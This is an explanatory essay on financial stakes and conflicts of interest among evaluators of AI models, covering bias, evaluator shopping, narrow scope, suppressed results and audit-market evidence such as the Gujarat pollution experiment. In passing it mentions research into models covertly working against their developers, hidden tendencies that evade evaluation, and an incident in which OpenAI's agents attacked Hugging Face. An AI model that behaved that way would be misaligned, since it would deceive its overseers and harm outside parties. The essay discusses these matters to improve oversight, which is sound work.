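# Evaluators with a Financial Stake in the AI Systems They Judge

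## What is a financial stake in an AI evaluation, and who can have one?

An AI evaluation examines what an AI model can do, how it fails, and whether its safeguards hold. The company that builds the model, called the developer, runs many evaluations itself and arranges others with outsiders. The results inform decisions about further training, release, purchases by businesses and governments, and regulatory requirements. A financial stake is anything of monetary value that an evaluator gains or loses depending on how a model or its developer fares. Many evaluators have one. Some own shares in the developer, some earn part of their income from its fees, and some would like to work there.

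### The people who judge AI models

Raters score or compare a model's outputs for pay. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones raters chose. Developers also use raters to measure whether a new model is better than its predecessor, but they mainly use the ratings for training.

A red-teamer tries to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can find the fault before someone else does. Red-teamers can be employees or outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop, mentions both a red team inside Microsoft that Victoria Westerhoff led and a network of outsiders that OpenAI asks to look for new risks, as described by the company's Lama Ahmad. Red-teamers' findings affect a model's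 safeguards and sometimes its release date.

The developer's own safety staff are the evaluators closest to the decision to release a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams usually assess first whether the model has dangerous capabilities and then whether the mitigations are good enough. Outsiders may confirm or supplement this work. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model to describe its tests and risks.

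Benchmark makers write standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models. The scores matter most to buyers and to developers' marketing departments. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to advertise new models by their results on coding and mathematics tests.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It publishes its assessments for the public, governments and companies, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so its work can inform regulators as well as decisions about releasing a model. Other evaluators serve buyers. Curi noted that the contractor Booz Allen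 evaluates AI systems for its clients. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, considers third-party evaluators crucial for businesses and governments to adopt advanced AI with confidence. Regulators may want more access than buyers do. Draft rules under the EU's AI Act, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented, would let official evaluations use a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

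Some third-party evaluators, called embedded evaluators, now send staff to work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz remarked that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which is fair because one firm can be both a consultant and an evaluator.

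An auditor is an outside party that gives a formal opinion on whether claims or practices meet a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes would do both, with deep access to non-public information, for users, insurers, investors and policymakers who can't check for themselves. Early outside testing fell well short of this. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its staff had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

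### What an evaluator can gain or lose

The most obvious financial stake is shares in the developer or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Developers commonly pay employees partly in both, so a safety researcher whose tests delay a launch may reduce the value of their own savings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

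A fee is payment for doing the evaluation. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo refuses contingent fees, which depend on what the evaluator finds. The most familiar contingent fee in software is the bug bounty, a reward that a company pays to whoever reports a flaw. An evaluator can also have a stake in repeat business. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's four months inside OpenAI as building on earlier joint projects, and an evaluator with that kind of standing relationship could lose future contracts if the relationship worsens.

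Other stakes involve no cash. Testing a large model takes a lot of computing, which developers often provide free as credits. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it describes as significant free tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of their models. Continued access can also be a stake, though its value is harder to estimate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. An organisation that raises money on the strength of its inside access has a financial reason to want that access to continue, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

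A job offer can be worth more to an individual evaluator than a fee. While METR was preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman (2026) drew attention to it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. On the checklist it filled in, METR had to say only whether any evaluator worked for the developer at the same time, and the correct answer was no.

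Past employment is a less clear case. Bak-Coleman also objects that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, credits a former OpenAI employee but omits the old job from its checklist. A past job is a financial stake only if some interest in the company remains, such as unsold shares or a wish to return. Readers may still have reason to want to know about it.

An evaluator can also have a stake through a funder's holdings, where its donor has a financial interest in an AI company but the evaluator itself does not. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, as donations without conditions. If Anthropic did badly, those donors would presumably have less to give. Another kind of stake is a competitor's investment, where a rival of the company being assessed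 has invested in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and nineteen months later OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman, who points this out, adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the shares.

### Which way a stake pulls

The direction of a stake depends on whether the evaluator would be better off after a favourable report or an unfavourable one. An evaluator that owns shares in the developer gains from a favourable report. A flat fee can also reward a favourable report if the evaluator hopes for renewal, even though the developer owes the fee either way. If a yearly contract is worth $500,000 and the evaluator believes that a clean report would raise the chance of renewal from 60% to 80%, the expected gain from a clean report is 0.2 × $500,000,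 or $100,000, although no clause in the contract mentions the findings. Continued access, free credits and a possible job likewise reward favourable findings to the extent that the evaluator expects the developer to hold a bad report against it. That incentive would be weaker if the developer visibly went on inviting its harshest critics.

Some financial stakes give evaluators a reason to report problems. A bug bounty pays only for faults, so a red-teamer on bounties has a reason to find many and to describe each as serious. Investment from a developer's competitor can create a similar incentive, because the competitor may profit if the model under test looks unsafe. Donations can too, since people who give to prevent AI catastrophes may well give more after an alarming result. METR (2025) told prospective donors in a progress report that each of its three main lines of work could use about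 $5 million in the following year. An evaluator that also sells safety tools may likewise benefit from alarming results. Apollo's announcement of its OpenAI pilot appears on a page with an invitation to try Watcher, an Apollo product. None of this is evidence that METR or Apollo exaggerates, but an evaluator that avoids one conflict of interest by refusing developers' money can still have a financial reason to report problems.

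An evaluator can have financial stakes that favor opposite verdicts. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, Goodfire has an investor that might gain from a poor verdict on OpenAI. But Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and a firm would have a strong reason to please a prospective buyer. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Opposite stakes don't necessarily balance, because they are rarely the same size and often belong to different people in the firm.

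Raters fit this scheme badly. Most have no reason to care whether the model does well. Their income depends on satisfying whoever assigns their tasks, which gives them a stake in agreeing with the instructions or with other raters.

### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest exists when a stake could sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Two evaluators with identical shareholdings have the same conflict, even if one slants the report and the other would refuse to. University rules take the same approach. MIT (2017), for example, addresses the possibility of bias in its policy on research conflicts and relies on full and prompt disclosure, and researchers who disclose a holding are not admitting wrongdoing.

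Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse them of dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues call developers' position a structural conflict of interest. A developer decides whether its own system is too risky to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market share, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The conflict would remain even if more scrupulous people replaced the staff.

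Independence in fact means being free of influence, while independence in appearance means being seen as free of it by an informed outsider. People who rely on an evaluation want independence in fact, but that depends on what went on in the evaluator's head, which even the evaluator may not know. Independence in appearance depends on things that people can look up, such as contracts, shareholdings and job histories. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's working test for independence in appearance. Staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The question is sensible, but the test is weak in that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's answer.

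One sense can apply without the other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated, and Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had concluded. That is a good answer to concerns about what influenced the investigators, but it does less for appearance, since a reader who learns of the marriage may trust the findings less whatever the dates were. The reverse also happens when an evaluator with a spotless public record is privately hoping for a job.

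An evaluator with no financial stake may still not look independent if its staff are friends with the developers whose systems they judge, or share their convictions. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to step aside from judging Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluate models. Both points can be true, in which case the disagreement is over how much expertise an evaluator could keep if it had fewer ties to the companies.

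### Where each stake is common

The marks below are estimates based on how each group usually earns its living and on the cases above. Formal audits of AI developers are still scarce, so the last column assumes that developers would hire auditors much as other companies hire accountants. A dash means the stake is rare or impossible.

| Kind of stake | Raters | Red-teamers | Developer's safety staff | Benchmark makers | Third-party evaluators | Auditors |
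|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and options in the developer | – | Some (employees) | Common | Some | – | – |
| Fee or salary from the developer | Common | Common | Common | Some | Some | Common |
| Contingent fee | – | Some (bounties) | – | – | – | – |
| Repeat business | Common | Common (outsiders) | – | Some | Common | Common |
| Free computing credits | – | Some | – | Some | Common | Some |
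| Continued access | – | Common (outsiders) | – | Some | Common | Common |
| Job offer | – | Some | Some (from rivals) | Some | Common | Some |
| Funder's holdings | – | – | – | Some | Common | – |
| Competitor's investment | – | – | – | Some | Some | – |

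## How does a stake change a judgement?

A financial stake can bias an evaluation even when nobody lies. Some evaluators knowingly write a more favourable report than the evidence supports, while others come to believe the favourable reading because it suits them. A developer can also get a favourable report from honest evaluators by choosing the one most likely to approve, limiting what they examine, or keeping their bad results private. The right remedy depends on which of these is happening, because a penalty that would deter deliberate misreporting does little to correct evaluators who believe they are being fair.

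### Deliberate shading

Shading means reporting a result as better or worse than the evaluator believes it to be. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault in a model and is tempted to pass the model anyway. Let p be the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, and V the value of the future work at risk. An honest report then costs the evaluator p × V on average. Let q be the chance that someone catches a false pass, and L the loss that would follow, so that a false pass costs q × L on average. For an evaluator that cares only about money, a false pass pays when

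p × V > q × L

Say p is 0.3, V is $2 million, q is 0.05 and L is $5 million. Honesty then has an expected cost of $600,000 and a false pass $250,000, so the false pass is cheaper by $350,000. If q rises to 0.2, the false pass costs $1 million and honesty is cheaper. The two costs are equal at q = 0.12. A regulator could instead leave q at 0.05 and raise the penalty, but L would have to exceed $12 million, and a small evaluator may not have that much to lose. Back-checks, in which someone independent repeats a sample of an evaluator's tests, raise q, and environmental regulators have tried them on pollution inspectors.

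The model leaves out conscience and treats the evaluator as a single decision-maker. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that an accounting firm may want accurate reports while an individual auditor's career depends on keeping one client happy. Suppose q is 0.2, so the firm would lose by a false pass. The employee responsible stands to lose $500,000 in future earnings if the client leaves, but only $400,000 if the false pass comes to light, because the firm absorbs most of the damage. Honesty then costs the employee an expected 0.3 × $500,000, or $150,000, while a false pass costs 0.2 × $400,000, or $80,000, so the employee is better off issuing a false pass that the firm would forbid.

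Accounting before the scandals of the early 2000s suggests how these quantities can change. Clients were more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so p was above zero. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, so a good relationship with a client was worth much more than the audit fee. A 1995 law also cut L by making each defendant in a securities fraud case liable for only its own share of the damage instead of the whole. Some shading was deliberate. Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide accurate figures from the public. But Moore and colleagues think such conscious corruption is the exception.

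### Unconscious bias

Psychologists have tested whether people who are trying to be fair still favour whoever hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were checking, and the other half that they had been hired by an outside investor. None of the problems had a clear answer under accounting rules. In one, a media company paid $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, and recorded the whole $212 million difference as goodwill, an intangible asset.

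Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an investor. The gap was modest, but the conditions made one less likely. There was no real client, and no money depended on the answer. Participants also had good reason to guard against bias, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in disgrace.

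For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and paid them small amounts of real money. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients. Then each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be impartial and a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although everyone had read the same information.

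The agents knew their role had affected their valuations but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. An evaluator filling in a conflict-of-interest form has to make the same kind of estimate.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus up to $10 in future business if the client chose to award it. The form of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Money could still matter, since only 56 agents were split among the three schemes and the sums were tiny. But the result suggests that a flat fee doesn't prevent bias, because agents on the flat fee favoured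 their clients even though they gained nothing by it. Payment did affect what agents told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's own valuation unchanged, and two-thirds of the revisions they suggested moved the figure further in the client's favour. About half of the other agents endorsed the client's valuation unchanged.

A third experiment held pay constant and varied how well agent and client knew each other, from never having met to having chatted for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The two sets of agents again disagreed by several million dollars, and closeness made no significant difference. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

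Earlier research on bargaining found similar results. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which students played the two sides of a lawsuit and guessed what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants', though both had read the same case documents. The paper attributes the difference to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to facts that help their side.

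If a stake biases people by making them overlook unhelpful facts, making them attend to those facts should reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with 49 pairs of business students and a $100,000 claim over a road accident. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs' predictions of the award exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average. When both sides first had to write down the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it, and they expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune.

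Simply reminding people to be neutral also seems useless. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case. Within 40 minutes of getting their roles, over half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the other side. A message asking some students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

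The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated a 1995 experiment and again found that pairs settled less often when they learned their roles before reading the case rather than after. Hippel and Hoeppner count the replication as a success. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses fit the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

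Findings about advocates may not carry over to evaluators, whose job is to be neutral from the start. The experiment with professional auditors bears on this doubt, and so does a study of forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie and Boccaccini offered experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in return for paid consulting. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports that 108 of these experts then scored the same offenders' files, some believing that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The bias was much greater on the more subjective of the two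 scoring tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. By analogy, a judgement that a model's safeguards are "adequate" would probably be more biased than a count of how many test questions it answered correctly.

It remains unclear how much of this effect is due to money. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" because the effect persists after people have left the role and no longer have a reason to favour one side. An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI developer removes one source of bias, but it may still see itself as working with the developer, and in these experiments that sort of attachment was enough to bias judgement.

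### Moral seduction

Laboratory experiments last an hour or so, while an evaluator may work with the same developer for years. In a 2006 article, Moore and colleagues describe how small biases could accumulate over that time, a process they call moral seduction. They argue that most professionals never decide to become corrupt, but go along with a series of small requests that each seem defensible at the time.

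In one example, an auditor's client uses an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The auditor doesn't object in the first year. In the second, the client goes slightly past the limit, and objecting would mean explaining why last year's accounts were acceptable. By the third year the practice clearly breaks the rules, but the auditor approves it to avoid admitting the earlier mistakes and hopes the client will fix it soon. In the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering it up together. An AI evaluator could lower its standards in the same way. It might accept a shortened test period for one model because the launch date was fixed, then find it hard to insist on the full period for the next model because it had already vouched for results from the shorter one.

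Several features of auditing make it easier to drift into favouring the client. An auditor approves or rejects accounts that the client has prepared, and people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. The auditor must also justify decisions to the client immediately and in person, whereas the investors who rely on the accounts are strangers. Rejecting biased accounts means a certain and immediate loss of income and goodwill, while approving them carries only some chance of disgrace later, and people facing such a choice often take the gamble.

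The argument is plausible, but some parts have less support than others. The four-year sequence is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse exposed a huge fraud, and no one has observed it step by step in an experiment. The 2010 experiment with auditors also gave no support to the idea that approving someone else's figures invites more bias than producing one's own. Moore and colleagues had half of their participants work out the right accounting before judging the company's version, and the order made no significant difference. This was a weak test, however, because both groups answered both questions within minutes.

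If moral seduction is common, investigators will usually find no written evidence of corrupt intent, because an auditor who sincerely believes a biased conclusion has no such intent to record. In hearings in 2000, US securities regulators wanted evidence that consulting fees had corrupted a particular audit, and the accounting industry replied that there wasn't a single case. Moore and colleagues compare the demand for such evidence to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. An evaluator may likewise be unaware of its own bias, so even its sincere assurance that money did not affect its findings is weak evidence.

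### Evaluator shopping

Even if every evaluator is unbiased, a developer can obtain a biased report by evaluator shopping, which means choosing the evaluator it expects to report most favourably. If five evaluators are available and each would independently pass a certain unsafe model with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. With ten evaluators, the chance is about 97%.

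The calculation assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If all five used the same tests and always agreed, hiring more of them would leave the chance at 30%. If they reached a shared verdict half of the time and independent verdicts the other half, the chance would be about 57%. The calculation also assumes that the developer can either foresee the verdicts or discard the ones it dislikes. Requiring developers to publish every report they commission would stop them discarding reports, but a developer that can predict who will be lenient needs to commission only one. It could learn a good deal from evaluators' published methods and past reports.

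Shopping also makes a pass nearly uninformative. Suppose that a safe model passes any one evaluation with probability 0.8, an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and a reader initially thinks the two equally likely. After a pass from a single evaluator whom the developer didn't select for leniency, the reader should be about 73% confident that the model is safe. If the developer could choose the best of five verdicts to show, a pass should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 55%, because nearly all safe models and most unsafe ones would pass at least one of the five evaluations. A reader who doesn't know about the other four evaluators will still be about 73% confident, which is much too high.

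Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, developed this idea for credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, the issuer of an asset wants a good price for it, so it sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. The issuer gains little from this when the asset is simple, because the ratings are much alike. Ratings of a complex asset differ enough to make choosing among them worthwhile, and the published ratings are then too high on average, even though each agency's own estimates are unbiased.

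Shopping for the highest score inflates it more when honest evaluators disagree more. If honest scores follow a bell curve around the true value, the best of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above it. On a 100-point safety score, that adds about one point if the standard deviation is one, and almost twelve if it is ten. Experts still argue about what to measure when evaluating whether a model would deceive its developer, so those evaluations are presumably closer to the second case. Competition doesn't help, since it gives the issuer more ratings to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias but could also make the market for information collapse.

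### Narrow scope

Even a careful and accurately reported evaluation can also mislead readers if it covers less than they assume. The developer may allow a week when the evaluator wanted a month, exclude a risky capability from testing, or supply an earlier version of the model.

Suppose a model has one serious fault, equally likely to lie in any of ten areas, and an evaluator always finds a fault in the areas it tests. If the evaluator has the budget to test six areas, chosen at random, it will find the fault 60% of the time. But a developer that correctly suspects where the fault lies can hide it by excluding that one area. The evaluator can then test the other nine perfectly and report that it found nothing serious.

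Evaluators have their own reasons to accept or suggest narrow terms. An evaluator that wants a contract may propose a quick, undemanding plan because it thinks a thorough one would lose to a rival's. In the shading model, q is then close to zero, because every statement in the report is true and there is no false pass for anyone to catch, so even a small V can be enough to sway the evaluator. Corrupt limits are also hard to tell from ordinary ones, because no evaluator can test everything and a developer may have good security reasons for restricting access.

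If a company materially limits the scope of a financial audit, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which is a standard way to tell readers that the approval comes with a reservation. METR's request that people not call its early work an audit served a similar purpose, though METR had to make it separately.

### Suppressed results

The developer may keep a bad result to itself. Suppose a perfectly accurate evaluator tests 100 models and fails 30 of them. If developers publish only the passes, the public sees 70 favourable reports. Every report is correct, but anyone who estimated the failure rate from them would put it at zero.

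A reader who knew a test had taken place could treat silence as bad news. If investors or customers consistently reasoned this way, a developer with a mediocre result would want to publish it to avoid being mistaken for one with a terrible result. Withholding a result therefore works best when the test itself is secret, or when developers have enough innocent reasons for silence, such as security, that readers can't infer much from it. Cole and Cooley conclude in *Rating Agencies* that credit ratings will always be somewhat distorted because those who buy ratings need not reveal them, though they defend the agencies' judgement as generally sound.

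An evaluator's stake affects what terms it accepts. An evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or access has little power to demand the right to publish, and little reason to protest when a result is withheld. Delaying a result can be almost as effective as withholding it, because a warning published three months after a model's release can still inform users but can no longer affect the decision to release.

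### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

The main argument against this concern is that developers pay for an outside report because others will believe it. If an evaluator passes bad models and people find out, they will stop believing its reports and developers will stop buying them, so even a selfish evaluator should protect its reputation. In Cole and Cooley's formal model of rating agencies, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though the rated companies pay for them. Cole and Cooley are therefore sceptical of the common view that this payment arrangement ruined the industry.

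*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a model to show that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings, profiting at the expense of that reputation. The paper also shows that, other things equal, a growing share of securities backed by risky US home loans received the top grade over the eight years before the paper. This fits the model's prediction, though the rise could have other explanations.

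In AI, the result is a reason to prefer a large testing company for which AI is a sideline over a specialist that depends on contracts with a few developers. It isn't decisive, because individual employees at the large company may still depend on one client, and specialists may know much more about the models.

Whether reputation deters false passes depends largely on q, the chance that someone catches one. The error has to become visible, this has to happen soon enough to matter, and outsiders have to be able to trace the error to the evaluator. Suppose these conditions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, each given the ones before. Then q is 0.05, the value at which the false pass was profitable in the shading example. If clear public records raised the last probability to 0.8, q would be 0.2 and honesty would be more profitable.

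Some AI evaluations meet these conditions well. If an evaluator announces that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to defeat and users defeat them the same day, everyone can see that the evaluator was wrong. Reputation can then reduce even unconscious bias, because readers will stop trusting evaluators who are often mistaken, whatever their intentions. Moore and colleagues are right that a distant threat won't make people correct a bias they don't notice, but repeated visible errors can put biased evaluators out of business.

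These conditions do not hold for the risks that worry safety researchers most. A model's hidden tendency to work against its developer might appear only in rare circumstances, and an evaluator could miss it in a dozen models without any public failure. A serious accident might come years later, with a lenient evaluation only one of many causes. Meanwhile, the evaluator's reputation among developers, who decide whom to invite next and may value someone easy to work with, changes after every contract. By the time an accident exposed the evaluator's error, the developer might well have replaced the model several times, and the evaluator could fairly say that its report concerned an older one.

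## What happens when the inspected firm picks and pays the inspector?

Inspectors tend to be more lenient when the firms they inspect choose them, pay them or can easily replace them. Researchers have found this pattern in pollution audits, car emissions tests, factory audits and bond ratings, but the size of the effect varies widely. It was largest in an Indian state where hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

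### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring the state's more polluting industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The court foresaw conflicts of interest, so an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

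These safeguards didn't work well. Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably made up at least some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, moving 233 to a new system for two years and leaving the other 240 in the old one.

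The new system made four changes. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool rather than having the plant pay. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Finally, staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.

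In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They scored each auditor by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, and averaging the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

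Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% in the back-checks. Auditors seem to have favoured figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

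Under the old system, 55.7% of back-check readings across all pollutants met the standard, but auditors reported passes for another 28.8% of readings. The new system cut these false passes by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings in the old system also averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

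Better auditors didn't cause the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

The plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in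 under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those very high readings were real.

### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment measured the combined effect of the four changes. Testing every combination separately would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is enough to detect only very large effects.

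Some of the changes would probably have done little alone. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings, or taken side payments from plants. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have gained from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors too little money to take the measurements. In the shading model, random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor loses by being honest, while back-checks make a false pass riskier.

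There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, just as accuracy pay began. The researchers didn't randomise this change, so something else happening at the same time could explain the jump. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check at a plant in the old system reported more accurately at other such plants afterwards, which suggests that back-checks helped on their own.

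The effect found in Gujarat would probably have the same direction elsewhere, but there is little reason to expect another 80% reduction. Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that one could argue the results reveal little about competent professionals. An auditor who never took a reading has much more room to improve than one who did the work and leaned slightly towards the client. Duflo and colleagues reply that the underlying conflict exists in every third-party audit market they know of, though they accept that the right reform depends on the market.

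It's also unclear whether the improvement would last, since back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, according to J-PAL, but that doesn't show the policy still works. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) put random assignment into national rules but left fees to later guidelines, and other clauses of the rules still refer to audits that the inspected company assigns.

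### Car owners who can go elsewhere

New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test but lets drivers choose the testing station. Most stations also do repairs, so a repeat customer is worth far more to them than the $11 to $27 test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

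Bennett and colleagues compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival seemed to have about three times the effect of the average one. They estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

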